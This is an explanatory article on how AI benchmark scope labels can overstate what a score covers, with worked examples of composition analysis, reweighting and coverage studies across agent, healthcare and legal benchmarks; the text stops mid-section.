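# What Benchmark Labels Cover: Domain, Component-Task and Agent-Task Scores for AI Systems

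## What a benchmark label claims, and three ways it can mislead

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare AI systems. Each item is a single question or task, such as an exam question, a bug to repair or a spreadsheet to build. When companies release a model, they publish its scores on about a dozen benchmarks. Few readers know the benchmarks by name, so the companies put a short label beside each score, such as "Robotics" or "Computer use". This scope label describes the ability or work the score is about, and it usually covers far more than the benchmark tested.

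Most people who read benchmark labels did not build the tests, and they often go by the label rather than the test itself. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) lists engineers, people choosing a model to deploy, operators, regulators and journalists among those who rely on benchmark scores.

### Labels in a release table

Anthropic announced the AI model Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. The product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, compares the model with four others on fourteen labeled tests.

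The row labelled "Robotics" gives Fable 5.2 a score of 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, against 27.6% for the previous version. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a full benchmark of 42 simulated tasks and 18 tasks on physical robots. The "Robotics" row covers only the simulated ones. All 42 test manipulation, the handling of objects, and use the same robot, a pair of arms mounted 0.6 metres apart. In one task, the robot has to remember what kind of object has disappeared along a conveyor belt and later pick out a matching one. The test is demanding, but it includes no walking robots, vehicles, drones or physical hardware. Chen and colleagues added the 18 physical tasks because simulation cannot fully reproduce contact between objects, motor errors or sensor noise.

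The table gives two scores for "knowledge work", 66.1% and 41.3%. The higher score comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, a private test of 91 tasks across four multi-week projects, in fields such as data science, product management and corporate strategy. The system has to work through thousands of files and produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos. The lower score comes from the test that Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) to measure the automation of remote work. Someone who wants to know how good the model is at knowledge work can't tell from the label which score to use.

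The "Computer use" row gives 89.3% on the "offline set" of OSWorld 2.1. A footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a rival model, defines the offline set of OSWorld 2.0 as the tasks that work without internet access.

These numbers are all correct, and Anthropic prints the name of the test under every label, so readers can look it up. But anyone who reads only the label will get a false idea of what the model did.

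### How a score gets its label

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark's items as a sample from a much larger set of possible items, and the choice of sample affects everything that follows. In its example, a mathematics exam forbids calculators, so the examiners pick numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A benchmark that reuses the exam would not predict how well a language model handles larger numbers. Sometimes the sample also differs between columns of the same table. Anthropic notes that each lab's scores on CyScenarioBench, one of its two "Cybersecurity" tests, are based on unique tasks, so the 76.3% for an Anthropic model and the 61% for an OpenAI model in that row come from different tasks under the same label.

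Then a system attempts the items. The system includes the model, its settings and safeguards, and any scaffold, which is the software that gives the model tools, instructions and a way to act. In the same "Cybersecurity" row, the 76.3% appears under Fable 5.2, but a note in the cell attributes it to Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards so that Anthropic can offer it to everyone, which means an ordinary subscriber gets a different system from the one that earned the score.

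Next, a rule turns each attempt into points. AA-Briefcase has a rubric, a list of checks for each task, and the 66.1% is a score on that rubric. Artificial Analysis also publishes an Elo rating, the kind used for chess players, which combines the rubric result with head-to-head comparisons of analysis and presentation. Fable 5.2 beats Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on the rubric, 66.1% to 61.2%, but loses to it on Elo, 1785 to 1800. A stricter rule, which counts only tasks where a model meets every criterion, can give a much lower score. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reported that when the benchmark came out in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the best rubric pass rate of any model but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks.

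After that comes the averaging. If the points for item *i* are *s*ᵢ and there are *n* items, the usual score is

score = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

Every item counts the same, so the kinds of work with the most items dominate the result. Those may simply be the kinds whose items were easiest to collect. Branford and Kraft cite an experiment by Uzunoglu, Li and Khashabi in which averaging over an unbalanced benchmark hid models' weaknesses in areas with few items.

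Whoever publishes a score chooses its label last, and nothing in the formula depends on that choice. Two publishers can therefore imply different claims with the same test items and results. Anthropic's table lists GPT-6 Astra's 41.4% on a test called AutomationBench under "Business workflows", while OpenAI's lists it under "Professional". Anthropic labels the model's 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam "Multidisciplinary reasoning", and OpenAI labels it "Academic". OpenAI's "Professional" heading also includes a test built on string quartet scores.

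Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, when testing things like personality that nobody can measure directly. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a score is evidence for the ability it supposedly measures. If construct validity is high, a model that scores well has the ability in some real sense. Otherwise, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

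Bean and colleagues, who reviewed 445 benchmarks for construct validity, break a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Construct validity can fail at any link between these parts. Coverage concerns whether the task's items represent all the important parts of the phenomenon. Psychologists call this part of construct validity content validity.

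### What a label names and what readers fill in

A scope label can be a domain, component-task or agent-task label. A domain label names a field of work, such as healthcare, law or, in Anthropic's table, robotics. A component-task label names one operation inside a larger system. A common one is "retrieval", finding the documents that another part of the system will use. An agent-task label, such as "computer use", names the environment in which an AI system acts, which could be a browser, a desktop or office software.

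Every test has a field (what its items are about), an operation (what the system has to do with them) and an environment (where the system does it). The label names only one of these, and readers tend to assume that the test was broad on the other two.

Medical licensing exams are a popular source of benchmark questions, often in multiple-choice form, and scores on them can end up under the label "healthcare". The label is accurate about the field, and the questions may well range over many specialties, but it can mislead readers about the operation and the environment. The operation is picking one answer from a short list, after the question writer has already gathered the relevant facts and set them out in a paragraph. The environment is a text prompt. A hospital manager who reads "healthcare: 95%" will probably think of operations and environments that the exam doesn't include, such as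 taking a history from a confused patient, writing a referral letter, or using a records system where the patient's allergy is listed three screens down.

Component-task and agent-task labels can lead readers to the same mistake, because they name a task but not a domain. A "retrieval" score may come entirely from encyclopedia articles, and a law firm couldn't tell that from the label. A "computer use" label doesn't specify which profession's work the system was doing.

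A label occasionally names less than the test requires. "Agentic search" in Anthropic's table refers to a benchmark whose code repository, *WANDR*, also describes extracting data systematically, distinguishing entities with similar names, and writing answers backed by evidence. A model could be excellent at finding pages and still score badly. It is therefore sensible to check the domain, component tasks and agent task that the test involved, whichever one the label names.

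### Three errors and their remedies

When a label misleads, the fault may lie in the claim, in the test or in the report.

Over-broad generalisation is a fault in the claim, which covers everything the label names when the evidence covers only part of it. Under-coverage is a fault in the test, which omits parts of what the label names or includes them too rarely to measure. Opaque coverage is a fault in the report, which does not show what the test included and what it left out.

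These problems often occur together, but each can occur alone. The table below uses an invented benchmark of 100 items labelled "customer support", on which a seller of AI systems publishes a score. At the companies in question, customer support consists of billing questions (50% of the work), technical faults (30%) and cancellations (20%). In each row, exactly one thing has gone wrong.

| Error | Items in the benchmark | What the report discloses | What the seller claims | Remedy |
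|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-broad generalisation | 50 billing, 30 faults, 20 cancellations; the seller ran only the billing items | The composition, and which items the seller ran | "Handles customer support" | Narrow the claim to billing questions |
| Under-coverage | 96 billing, 4 faults, no cancellations | The full composition | "Answers billing questions" | Add items on faults and cancellations |
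| Opaque coverage | 50 billing, 30 faults, 20 cancellations; the seller ran all of them | The label and the total score | "Handles customer support" | Publish the composition |

A benchmark's composition is the share of its items that falls in each part of the work. Where the seller ran only the billing items, adding new items to the benchmark would not help, because it already had good items on the other parts and the seller did not use them. Where the benchmark has only four items on technical faults, the seller has been careful and honest, but a buyer still learns almost nothing about faults, since a single item moves the result for that part by 25 points. Publishing the composition shows the buyer how few items cover faults, but does not make the result more reliable. Where the report gives only a total, the seller's claim is justified, but the buyer cannot know that, because the report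 would look the same if all 100 items had been about billing.

Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026), in *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, give the example of a claim that an AI system produces the fewest cases of bias and hallucination in "clinical patient care", when nearly all of the testing concerned electronic medical records. The claim is too broad, and the test covers too little of what the label names. They argue that these two faults go unnoticed, and exaggerated claims follow, because of a third: evaluators do not say clearly what they are testing before they test it.

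Under-coverage can also result from where the items came from, without anyone making a grand claim. Branford and Kraft describe a benchmark marketed by its makers as a test of facts about the world, but whose questions are mostly about the Western world, and call it "effectively misleading". There is some evidence that the case is realistic. Kraft, Simon and Schimmler analysed 20 question-answering datasets and found that several contained too many questions about men and about Western places.

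One label with opaque coverage is "Internal Design Tasks", a row under "Professional" in OpenAI's table on which GPT-6 Astra scores 50.0%. No footnote explains what the tasks are, how many there are or what counts as design. Developers can fit their models to test items once they are public, as Hollek and colleagues acknowledge, which is a good reason to withhold the questions but not a description of them. AA-Briefcase is also private, but Artificial Analysis states the number of tasks and projects, the kinds of document the system must produce and some of the fields covered.

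### Broken items and contamination

Two other faults also make benchmark scores misleading, and discussions of benchmark quality easily run them together with coverage.

An item is broken when a correct attempt cannot earn the points or a wrong one can. The answer key may contain a mistake, a required file may be missing, or the grading program may reject a valid solution. The remedy is to check each item and repair or delete the broken ones. Bean and colleagues recommend such checks especially for large or automatically generated sets. Contamination means that the model saw test items or their answers during training, so the score partly reflects memory. Contamination can be addressed by testing the model on new items.

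Fixing broken items and preventing contamination do not improve coverage. Suppose doctors wrote a medical exam last week, a second group of doctors checked the answer key, and the exam was given on a computer with no internet connection. It would have no broken items and no contamination, but labeling it "healthcare" would be as misleading as giving an old exam that label, because it still consists of picking answers from a list.

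OpenAI's cybersecurity results are a real example of this. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models might have been exposed to these older vulnerabilities, so it built a second version from ones dating from June to August 2026. On that version Astra scored 39.0%, and the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The drops are consistent with contamination but do not prove it, since the newer vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit. Either way, 39.0% is the better guide to how Astra would do on unfamiliar vulnerabilities. But it is no better than the original score as a measure of "Cybersecurity", the heading under which both appear, because both versions test only whether a model can write exploits. Neither tests whether it can detect an intruder in a company's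 network or help the company recover afterwards.

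## How to work out what a score covers

Anyone who can see a benchmark's items can work out what its score covers. They write down what the label names, choose a list of categories made independently of the benchmark, tag every item, compute the share of items in each category, compare those shares with the shares in real use, and put bounds on what they still don't know. Someone who can see only the total score can do only the last step, and their bounds will be much wider.

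Suppose a retailer wants an AI system to handle its customer support. A seller offers one that solved 170 of 200 items (85%) on a benchmark labelled "customer support".

### Write down what the label names

The retailer should list what its customer support involves before opening the benchmark. Someone who has just read 200 items about passwords, bills and refunds may well assume that those topics cover all of customer support, and so overlook what the benchmark omits. The retailer's own list has a fourth topic, delivery problems. It also specifies an operation and an environment, which a domain label leaves open. The system has to settle the customer's request in the company's order database, not just explain the returns policy.

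A buyer can define the label by its own needs, but checking whether a benchmark matches its advertising requires the makers' definition. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) does this check on BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks and about 839,000 items. One researcher read each benchmark's abstract and documentation and noted the advertised subjects. A colleague then did the same, and they agreed on 91.7% of the benchmarks. Of the English items, 65.1% fell outside the advertised subjects. ToolBench, for instance, includes items that require knowledge of historical basketball rosters.

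### Choose categories from outside the benchmark

Many benchmarks come with categories, but these describe only what the makers put in. It takes an outside list to show what is missing.

For work, researchers often use O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the tasks people do in them. Version 30.2 has 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs, according to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026). O*NET was not designed to favor any benchmark, and its occupation codes match those in US employment statistics, so researchers can look up how many people do each kind of work. But it describes human jobs in one country, and it is too coarse for the retailer, whose whole support desk might come under "customer service representatives".

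The alternative is to build a list from records of real use. For *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), annotators read real student questions and grouped them by what the student was trying to do, such as finding a class schedule. A list like this fits the work closely, but it can't include requests that were never recorded. If the retailer's customers always telephone about damaged parcels, a list built from its chat records will have no category for them.

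Building a list of topics also involves many small judgements about which ones to merge. Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026), in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, had a language model propose topics for eleven collections of climate text and then merge the ones that overlapped. They repeated the merging with different models and settings so that the result would not depend on a single set-up, then finished the list by hand, ending with 25 topics.

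Categories can be based on something other than topic. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) groups items by difficulty, measured by how well several models do on them. Other researchers derive groups statistically from patterns in models' scores.

It is also possible to do without a list. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built *BenchBrowser*, a search tool for benchmark items. A user describes a need in plain words, a language model writes a few example questions for it, and the tool finds the most similar items among tens of thousands from more than 20 benchmark suites. Changing "programming in Python" to "programming in Go" sharply reduced the number of relevant items, which suggests that a "programming" score may mostly reflect Python. Search is fast and suits people whose needs match no official category. But it can't show what share of a benchmark covers each topic, because it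 returns only the best matches and doesn't count the rest. It also misses relevant items. In a test on academic subjects, where Diddee and colleagues already knew which items belonged to each subject, the best version found about 42% of them in its top 20 results. They consider that figure conservative because some of the subjects overlapped, but an empty search result is still weak evidence that a benchmark lacks something.

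Finer categories expose more gaps but contain fewer items. If the retailer split 200 items into 50 categories, each would contain four on average, too few to give a reliable score. The retailer therefore keeps its original four categories.

### Tag every item

The tag should describe what an item requires, not what it mentions. The instructions for BenchHub's tagging model give the example of a question about counting apples, which belongs under mathematics rather than food.

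Some items belong in two categories. A customer who paid twice by mistake and wants the money back has both a billing problem and a refund request. Putting the item in one category hides the other, and counting it fully in both makes the shares add up to more than 100%. Liu and colleagues allowed up to three labels per query, ranked by relevance, and split the query's weight among them. The weights are 2/3 and 1/3 for two labels, and 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for three.

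Two people can tag 200 items in an afternoon, working separately so that they can see how often they agree. For larger sets, researchers use a language model and check a sample by hand. In one such check, BenchHub's tagger got the subject right for 87.1% of items. On a harder sample, made up of items with at least two subject labels, its F1 score was 0.835 for broad subjects and 0.754 for narrow ones. F1 is 1 when there are no errors and falls when labels are wrong or missing.

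Errors at this rate have little effect on broad findings. When BenchHub deliberately scrambled 30% of the subject labels, the share of English items outside their advertised subjects rose only from 65.1% to about 69%, and the models' rankings hardly changed.

Tagging errors can distort the scores of small categories much more. The retailer's benchmark has 120 password items and 20 refund items, and the system solved 8 of the refund items. Suppose a tagger wrongly puts 6 password items under refunds, and the system solved all six. The tagger has still tagged about 97% of the items correctly, but the refund category now has 14 successes out of 26 items, so its success rate appears to be 54% instead of 40%. It is worth having a person check every item in a small category, even when a model tags the rest.

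### Compute the composition

Once every item has a tag, the only step left is to count the tags. The last column of this table comes from the retailer's records and covers only the three kinds of request that the benchmark tests.

| Category | Items | Solved | Success rate | Share of benchmark | Share of retailer's requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | 120 | 114 | 95% | 60% | 30% |
| Billing | 60 | 48 | 80% | 30% | 30% |
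| Refunds | 20 | 8 | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| All three | 200 | 170 | 85% | 100% | 100% |

The crudest summary is presence coverage, the percentage of categories with at least one item. The benchmark has items in three of the retailer's four categories, so its presence coverage is 75%. It would still be 75% if the benchmark had 198 password items, one billing item and one refund item.

The composition, 60/30/10, is more informative. When there are too many categories to print, a single number can show how concentrated the composition is. If *w*ₖ is the share of items in category *k*, the effective number of categories is

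effective number = 1 / (*w*₁² + *w*₂² + … + *w*ₖ²)

Dividing 1 by the sum of the squared category shares measures how concentrated a benchmark is. If the shares are equal, the result is the actual number of categories. For three categories with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, it is 1 / (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 2.17, so the benchmark is about as concentrated as one with 2.17 equal categories. The result doesn't show which category dominates, and a low value isn't necessarily bad. If 60% of a retailer's requests were about passwords, a benchmark with 60% password items would have the right share of them.

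### Compare it with the target mix

The target mix is the share of each kind of work in real use. For the retailer's three tested categories, it is 30% passwords, 30% billing and 40% refunds. To find out how the system would score on that mix, the retailer multiplies each success rate by the category's share of real requests instead of its share of the benchmark:

0.30 × 95% + 0.30 × 80% + 0.40 × 40% = 68.5%

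Reweighting has lowered the score by 16.5 points without changing any answer. Survey statisticians call this post-stratification and use it when a poll has reached too many people of one kind. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends that benchmark publishers report scores weighted by deployment wherever they can.

Choosing the target mix requires a judgement about what matters. The retailer counted requests, but a refund may take an employee ten times as long as a password reset, so a mix based on staff time would give refunds even more weight. OpenAI's benchmark GDPval uses tasks chosen for their economic value. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *JobBench*, object that this treats workers as labour to replace. They chose their 130 tasks using a survey of more than 1,500 workers on which of their duties they would like AI to take over. Both benchmarks could carry the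 label "journalism", but their tasks differ. Reporters wanted help with checking facts against sources, so one JobBench task involves comparing water-quality data across several years. Li and colleagues compare this with a GDPval task that involves editing an article from sources someone has already gathered.

Whatever the basis, the retailer should fix the target mix before looking at the results, because a seller could get any score from 40% to 95% out of this system's results by changing the mix.

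Liu and colleagues made this comparison on real data, tagging questions from ClimaQA, a benchmark of climate knowledge, and about 6,000 climate queries that people had put to AI systems. The queries came from two general chat logs and a climate chatbot for the French public. These three sources had very similar mixes of topics, so the target mix is less likely to be a quirk of one website. Atmospheric science's share of questions was about 63 percentage points larger in the benchmark than among real users, who asked much more about climate policy and the energy transition. About 60% of the benchmark's questions were requests for a fact, roughly 40 points more than among real users, who more often wanted advice or help with writing. The types of question differed even within atmospheric science, so adding questions on policy would not have fixed the problem. Other researchers have made the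 same kind of comparison with consumers' health queries.

A single number can also summarise the difference between two compositions. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits when the compositions are identical and 1 bit when they have no categories in common. At the university it describes, class schedules accounted for 27.0% of students' real questions but 8.3% of the synthetic test questions, and the divergence across all categories was 0.203 bits. For the retailer, the divergence was 0.106 bits.

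Reweighting a benchmark's subjects sometimes changes which model comes first. BenchHub tested 15 models on four different mixes of subjects, and the average model's score varied by 3.39 points in English and 4.95 in Korean. On a test built for an English legal chatbot, the top model was not the one that had won on a generic mix. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) found that the ranking stayed the same under three weightings of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The leading model scored 79.7% when every subject had equal weight, 79.6% when subjects were weighted by their number of items, and 77.6% when scientific subjects had double weight.

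These findings are compatible because reweighting changes a system's score only if the system does better in some categories than in others, and it can reverse the order of two systems only if each beats the other in at least one category. The leader on MMLU was about ten points ahead of the runner-up under all three mixes. In BenchHub, 29.5% of pairs of models changed order between science and "art and sports".

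### Put limits on what is still unknown

The 68.5% applies only to the three kinds of request that the benchmark tests. The retailer's fourth category, delivery problems, makes up 20% of all its requests, and the benchmark has no items on it. No weighting can fix this, since there is no success rate to weight. But the system can't do worse than 0% on delivery problems or better than 100%, so its score for everything the label names must lie between

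0.80 × 68.5% + 0.20 × 0% = 54.8%

and

0.80 × 68.5% + 0.20 × 100% = 74.8%

The gap between these limits always equals the untested share, here 20 points. The retailer may have good reasons to expect a result near the middle, but those reasons would have to come from outside this benchmark.

Even the tested categories involve some luck, because the 20 refund items are a sample of all the refund requests there could be. For a success rate *p* measured on *n* items, the standard error is

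√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error for refunds is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 20), or about 11 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the true success rate on refunds could plausibly be from 19% to 61%. The standard error is only 2 points for passwords and 5 for billing.

Reweighting makes this problem worse because it gives more weight to the category with the fewest items. The reweighted score of 68.5% is closer to what the retailer wants to know, but its standard error is about 4.7 points, compared with about 2.2 for the original 85%. The benchmark would need about 90 refund items to measure performance on refunds to within 10 points either way.

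These limits still assume that the refund requests in the benchmark resemble the retailer's real ones. According to Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, this kind of adjustment requires that every kind of case that occurs in real use has some chance of appearing in the test, and that cases with the same tags are equally difficult in both. If the real cases differ in ways the tags don't capture, the adjusted score can be too high.

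Lin and colleagues derive a worst-case limit for this error. The limit grows with how strongly the unobserved feature affects performance and with how much the feature's frequency differs between the test and real use. Because nobody can measure either quantity directly for an unobserved feature, Lin and colleagues suggest using observed features as a guide to plausible values.

If the retailer knows what the feature is, it can use a simpler method. Suppose half of its refund requests involve gift cards, but none of the benchmark's do. These gift-card requests make up 20% of the work in the three tested categories. If the system could score anything from 0% to 100% on them, the 68.5% becomes a range from 60.5% to 80.5%.

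### When only the total is public

Sellers often publish the total and nothing else. If the retailer also knows what share of the items fell in a category, it can still work out limits for the system's score on that category. Call the total score *s*, the category's share of the items *w*, the score on the category *a* and the score on all the other items *b*. Then

*s* = *w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *b*

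and therefore

*a* = (*s* − (1 − *w*) × *b*) / *w*

The retailer doesn't know *b*, but it must lie between 0 and 1. The lowest possible *a* corresponds to a perfect score on everything else (*b* = 1), and the highest to complete failure on everything else (*b* = 0). Since *a* must also lie between 0 and 1, its limits are

max(0, (*s* − (1 − *w*)) / *w*) ≤ *a* ≤ min(1, *s* / *w*)

For passwords, which make up 60% of the items, the lower limit is (0.85 − 0.40) / 0.60 = 75%. For billing it is 50%. For refunds the formula gives a negative number, so the lower limit is 0%, and the seller could truthfully report 85% even if the system had failed every refund item. The upper limit is 100% for all three.

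A total score guarantees that a system got some of a category's items right only if the category's share of the benchmark is larger than the system's overall failure rate. A system that scores 85% could have failed every item in a category that makes up 15% or less of the benchmark. At 97%, that threshold falls to 3%, which is one reason very high scores are more informative than middling ones. These limits apply only to the items in the benchmark, and sampling error adds uncertainty when the score is used to predict performance on other items.

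### How 43 agent benchmarks compare with the US labour market

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford applied much of this procedure to a whole field in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026). They collected 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks in total. Each benchmark had to make a system act in an interactive environment, such as a web browser, and include at least some tasks that corresponded to real work.

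The researchers took two lists from O*NET. The domain list divides 23 job families, such as business and financial operations, into occupations, such as accountants, and then into tasks, such as preparing adjusting journal entries. The skill list has 41 work activities that occur across many jobs, such as "getting information". The researchers call a route from the top of a list to the bottom a "path".

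They selected 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks to tag, drawing tasks from the larger benchmarks in batches of five until new batches added little coverage. They gave the language model GPT-5 each task's instructions and both lists, and asked it for every path that applied. GPT-5 found a valid domain for 91.2% of the tasks and a valid skill for 95.5%.

The paper gives two accounts of the human check. The main text describes a random sample of 90 tasks and two annotators, with 90.9% agreement on domains and 89.3% on skills. An appendix describes 20 tasks from each benchmark and three graduate students, with agreement of 92% and 93%. In both accounts, people disagreed with the model's tags about 7% to 11% of the time. Some tasks were ambiguous. For example, "Build a music recommendation system" could belong to media or computing.

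Wang and colleagues define coverage as

coverage = number of different paths that the tasks touch / number of paths in the list

By this measure, the 43 benchmarks together covered 56.5% of the domain list and 85.4% of the skill list. Skill coverage is higher because one task can involve several skills while staying within one line of work.

Programming and mathematics dominate the benchmark examples, although that job family accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. Management makes up 1.4% of the examples and legal work 0.3%, even though the researchers classify 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital. The skills covered are mostly "getting information" and "working with computers", and the benchmarks largely leave out interacting with other people.

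The 1.4% and 0.3% are shares of 19,179 examples, which is more than the number of tasks in the sample, probably because a task with two domains counts twice. If so, the percentages describe the sample rather than all 72,342 tasks. WebShop and WebArena each contributed 300 tasks to the sample, although WebShop has 12,251 and WebArena has 812.

The sampling could also have missed rare kinds of work. If legal tasks made up 0.3% of a large benchmark, a random sample of 300 would have a 41% chance of containing none.

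### Why touching a category is not enough

A category counts as covered if it contains at least one task, so legal work, with 0.3% of the examples, adds as much to the coverage figure as programming does. The study includes only nine tasks from the Remote Labor Index, the freelance-work benchmark by Mazeika and colleagues, yet those nine tasks give the benchmark a domain coverage of 21.7%.

The categories behind these figures may also be very broad. Every domain percentage in the table of 43 benchmarks is a fraction of 23, such as 21.7% (5/23) and the overall 56.5% (13/23). Since O*NET has 23 job families, the percentages probably count families rather than full paths, although this is only inferred from the arithmetic. If so, a single bookkeeping task would mark all of business and financial operations as covered.

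*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) shows how many of an occupation's relevant work activities a benchmark tests. One occupation has only three items, which test one of its six activities. Another has 145 items, but they test only four of its 13 activities. Both would count as covered if the researchers had recorded only whether each occupation appeared.

Another improvement is to weight categories by how many people work in them. For each skill, *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) calculates what share of the workers who use that skill are in occupations that the test represents. A small occupation then counts for less than a large one, but a single task can still represent a whole occupation. A minimum, such as 30 items per category, would prevent that.

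### Checking the result with a second list

Any list of categories is arbitrary to some degree, and the choice of list can make a benchmark look broader than it is. For example, someone could divide the areas it covers well into many categories and lump the rest together. The best check is to repeat the analysis with another list and see which findings still hold.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) made such a list for their benchmark, Agents' Last Exam. It divides digital work into 55 subfields and leaves out industries where the core work is physical. They then matched earlier benchmarks to the same subfields. Four well-known benchmarks appear in both studies: GDPval, OSWorld (tasks in desktop software), WebArena (tasks on websites) and SWE-bench (repairs to open-source Python code).

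| Benchmark | Job families touched, from Wang and colleagues' percentages | Subfields touched, according to Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 11 of 23 (48%) | 16 of 55 (29%) |
| WebArena | 9 of 23 (39%) | 4 of 55 (7%) |
| OSWorld | 7 of 23 (30%) | 5 of 55 (9%) |
| SWE-bench | 3 of 23 (13%) | 5 of 55 (9%) |

GDPval is the broadest of the four on both lists, and SWE-bench is narrow on both, so those findings look reliable. WebArena looks broad on only one list, where it touches three times as many categories as SWE-bench. On the other list, it touches fewer than SWE-bench. This may be partly because Sun and colleagues classified the categories that each benchmark publishes, such as its websites or repositories, while Wang and colleagues classified individual tasks. A shopping website counts as retail under the first approach, but a task on that website might count as accounting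 or marketing under the second.

Both studies also found large gaps in the field's overall coverage. Together, the 16 earlier benchmarks that Sun and colleagues examined missed 13 of the 55 subfields. However, both lists draw on US occupational classifications, so they may have some of the same omissions. A list built from usage logs would be a more independent check.

Results can differ even with the same list. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) also uses O*NET's 41 work activities, but assigns whole benchmarks to them rather than single tasks. Its 452 benchmarks cover only 24 of the activities, while Wang and colleagues found that 43 benchmarks covered 35 (85.4%). One of the 24, "developing objectives and strategies", has only two benchmarks, a version of GDPval and the Uniform Bar Exam. A coverage percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the list, the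 tagging rule and the number of items in each category.

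## Checking a healthcare or legal score

Doctors and lawyers have to pass exams before they can practise, and benchmark makers can easily get questions with an answer key from old exam papers. Many scores labelled "healthcare" or "law" are therefore exam scores. Healthcare results apply across countries better than legal ones do. Kidneys work the same way everywhere, even if insurers and common diseases differ, but a correct answer about inheritance can be wrong in another jurisdiction.

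### What to look up first in healthcare

The first thing to check about a healthcare score is whose task the system was doing. A patient asking about a rash, a doctor adjusting a prescription and an administrator asking an insurer to approve a scan have different tasks, and a system can be good at one and poor at another. It also matters whether the system worked from a tidy exam question or from a patient's record, which may hold years of notes unrelated to the current problem. The specialty, the patients' ages, the country and the language are the next things to check.

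MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, shows why these details matter. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) uses 6,150 of its questions and lists them under "Medical Diagnosis". The paper's breakdown by subject includes 1,203 questions on dentistry (20%) and 999 on physiology, biochemistry and anatomy (16%). Only six are on psychiatry, so a system that got all of them wrong would lose about 0.1 percentage points.

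*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) scored 56 medical benchmarks against 46 criteria. A language model proposed the scores, and three researchers corrected them. The paper judged 37 of the benchmarks (66%) insufficiently diverse or representative. Half followed no formal medical standard, and a third measured only one thing, such as accuracy. The paper says the benchmarks are far from clinical practice because developers prefer convenient exam questions to data that reflect how clinics work.

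HealthBench, from OpenAI, uses 5,000 health conversations instead of multiple-choice questions. A grader checks the system's reply against a list of criteria that doctors wrote. The system only has to write a good reply, not search a record or order a test.

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a doctor's daily work. Its 100 tasks, across 21 specialties, are based on real electronic consultations, in which a family doctor sends a specialist a question and the specialist reads the patient's record and writes back. For each task, the AI system gets access to a working record system loaded with the patient's data. It has to find the relevant results, decide what to do, place orders such as a prescription or a scan, and write a note, which takes 27 tool calls on average. Programs check, for instance, whether the right drug is in the record at the right dose,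 and a language model grades much of the reasoning and writing. A task counts as solved only if the AI system passes all its checkpoints.

The best model solved 46% of the tasks when the benchmark came out. The score covers many specialties but only one American health system, because all the records come from Stanford. The AI system can send a patient a message, but no patient replies. This omission matters because in AgentClinic, an earlier simulation that Liu and colleagues cite, the system has to question a patient before making a diagnosis, and its accuracy can fall to a tenth of what it is on ready-made questions.

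### What 18,707 consumer health questions are about

*The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the composition of six public benchmarks that contain questions from patients and other consumers. Two consist of short questions like those people type into a search engine, and a third, MedRedQA, consists of posts to a forum where doctors answer. The others are HealthBench and two sets of prompts about sleep and fitness data from wearable devices. The researchers, all at Apple, started with 20,034 queries and removed 1,327 that seemed to come from health professionals, leaving 18,707.

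The researchers gave each query a profile with 16 fields. Some fields describe its context, such as the patient's age group, whether the query is part of a longer conversation and whether it includes test results. Others give the topic or the person's intent, such as checking a symptom or managing a condition. They decided against the standard medical coding systems because those assume a confirmed diagnosis, which someone typing a question at home usually lacks.

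GPT-5.2 tagged the written queries, and a program with fixed rules tagged the wearable ones. To check GPT-5.2's tags, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 tag 4,967 HealthBench queries as well. The two models agreed on 90.0% of tags on average, with 98.6% agreement on age group but only 83.7% on intent. Two physicians then reviewed tags on 80 queries, half of them chosen because the models had disagreed, and found about 97% of GPT-5.2's tags reasonable. This test is fairly lenient, since a physician may accept a tag they wouldn't have picked. The fixed rules did much worse on medical conditions, marking all 1,750 fitness prompts as being about obesity, so the researchers discarded that field for the wearable data.

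They found four gaps. This table gives one figure for each.

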